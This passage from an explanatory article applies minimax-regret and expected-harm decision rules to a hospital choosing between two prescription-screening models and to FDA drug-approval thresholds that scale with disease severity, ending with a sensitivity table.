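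But the hospitals could use both models, and Manski found that splitting cases between two such options can be the best choice under this rule. B would read about 3% of the prescriptions, which would limit the largest regret to about 145 whether or not B is defective. That is only slightly better than 150, and at a 10% chance of the defect it means about 10 more expected misses than keeping A. The gain would come from learning whether B is defective. Over a year, a defective B would miss about 150 of its roughly 3,000 prescriptions, while a sound one would miss one or two, and the hospitals could raise or lower B's share as the results came in. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval* studies this kind of problem, where a new group of patients arrives each period and a planner must choose between a familiar treatment and one whose properties nobody knows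 yet.

### How the severity of a disease changes the answer

Drug regulators have usually set the same limit for every disease on the chance that a drug with no effect will pass a trial. The FDA's limit for an ordinary trial is 2.5%. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the limit would be if the agency minimised expected harm to patients. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual limit, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than usual.

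The method weighs two mistakes, as the hospitals did. One is approving a drug that doesn't work but has side effects, and the other is rejecting a drug that works. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, sets out the steps. It measures harm on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. It puts the harm of a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, based on American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease, based on deaths and disability among people who have it. Severity was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

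They then assumed an even chance that a new drug works, and looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm. This included harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial and harm from delaying a good one. In this version, the best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes. The best trial for pancreatic cancer was less than half the size of the one for diabetes (1,027 patients in each group, against 2,387), because a larger trial takes longer and dying patients have to wait for a good drug.

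A limit of 27.9% is the chance that a useless drug passes, not the share of approved drugs that would be useless. If half of all new drugs work, and nearly all of those pass, about 22% of the drugs approved under this limit would be useless. Under the usual limit, with a trial that detects 90% of the drugs that work, about 3% would be useless.

The hospitals' 3% comes from the same reasoning. After the trial or test, the decision-maker should accept the new option if the chance that it is bad is below:

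harm of a wrong rejection / (harm of a wrong rejection + harm of a wrong approval)

For the hospitals this is 150/(150 + 4,800), or 3%, and for pancreatic cancer it is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. Patients with pancreatic cancer had almost no other effective treatment, so a useless drug did them little harm by comparison. The hospitals' patients already have A, which catches 99.8% of dangerous prescriptions.

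The drug figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. If the chance that a new drug for pancreatic cancer works is 60% instead of 50%, Montazerhodjat and Lo's limit rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. They also count the full severity of the disease as the harm of rejecting a good drug. Most good drugs relieve only part of a disease, so the limits for the deadliest diseases may be too high. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues applied the method to heart failure in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (2023). They found that the limit could fall below 2.5% when a device was riskier or patients were more risk-averse.

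*Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests that patients with a serious, fast-moving illness and few treatments may accept more uncertainty to get a device sooner, while those with a milder illness may prefer to wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed that a board of patients estimate how harmful each mistake would be and advise the FDA. The hospitals could use such a board too, because their patients don't choose which model reads their prescriptions, and someone has to decide whether missing a painkiller overdose is as bad as ten ordinary misses.

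The FDA has begun to allow for this kind of reasoning. Its January draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes the 2.5% limit as the usual standard. But it says that a company and the agency might instead set a pass mark that minimises expected loss, and might consider how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Witold (2026), in *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, welcomes this but points out that the draft gives it only one very general paragraph, and doubts that anyone could confidently design a trial from it.

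### Where the choice reverses

The table below changes one quantity at a time. Unless noted otherwise, the chance of the defect is 10%, the test takes 73 days and is certain to reveal it, all misses are equally severe, and nobody notices the defect in use.

| Quantity | Keep A | Switch to B now | Test B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the defect, if no test can reveal it | Above 3% | Below 3% | No benefit |
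| The same, if the defect's misses are ten times as severe | Above 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No benefit |
| Chance of the defect, if the test will reveal it | Only if the defect is certain | Below 0.6% | Above 0.6% |
| Chance that the test reveals the defect | Below 72% | Never | Above 72% |
| Length of the test, if the chance of the defect is 1% | Never | Over 118 days | Under 118 days |
| Time taken to notice a defective B and withdraw it | Over 103 days, if no test can reveal the defect | Under 20 days | Over 20 days |
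| A's miss rate, including dangers that only B would catch | Below 0.55%, if no test can reveal the defect | Above 1.8% | Between 0.05% and 1.8% |
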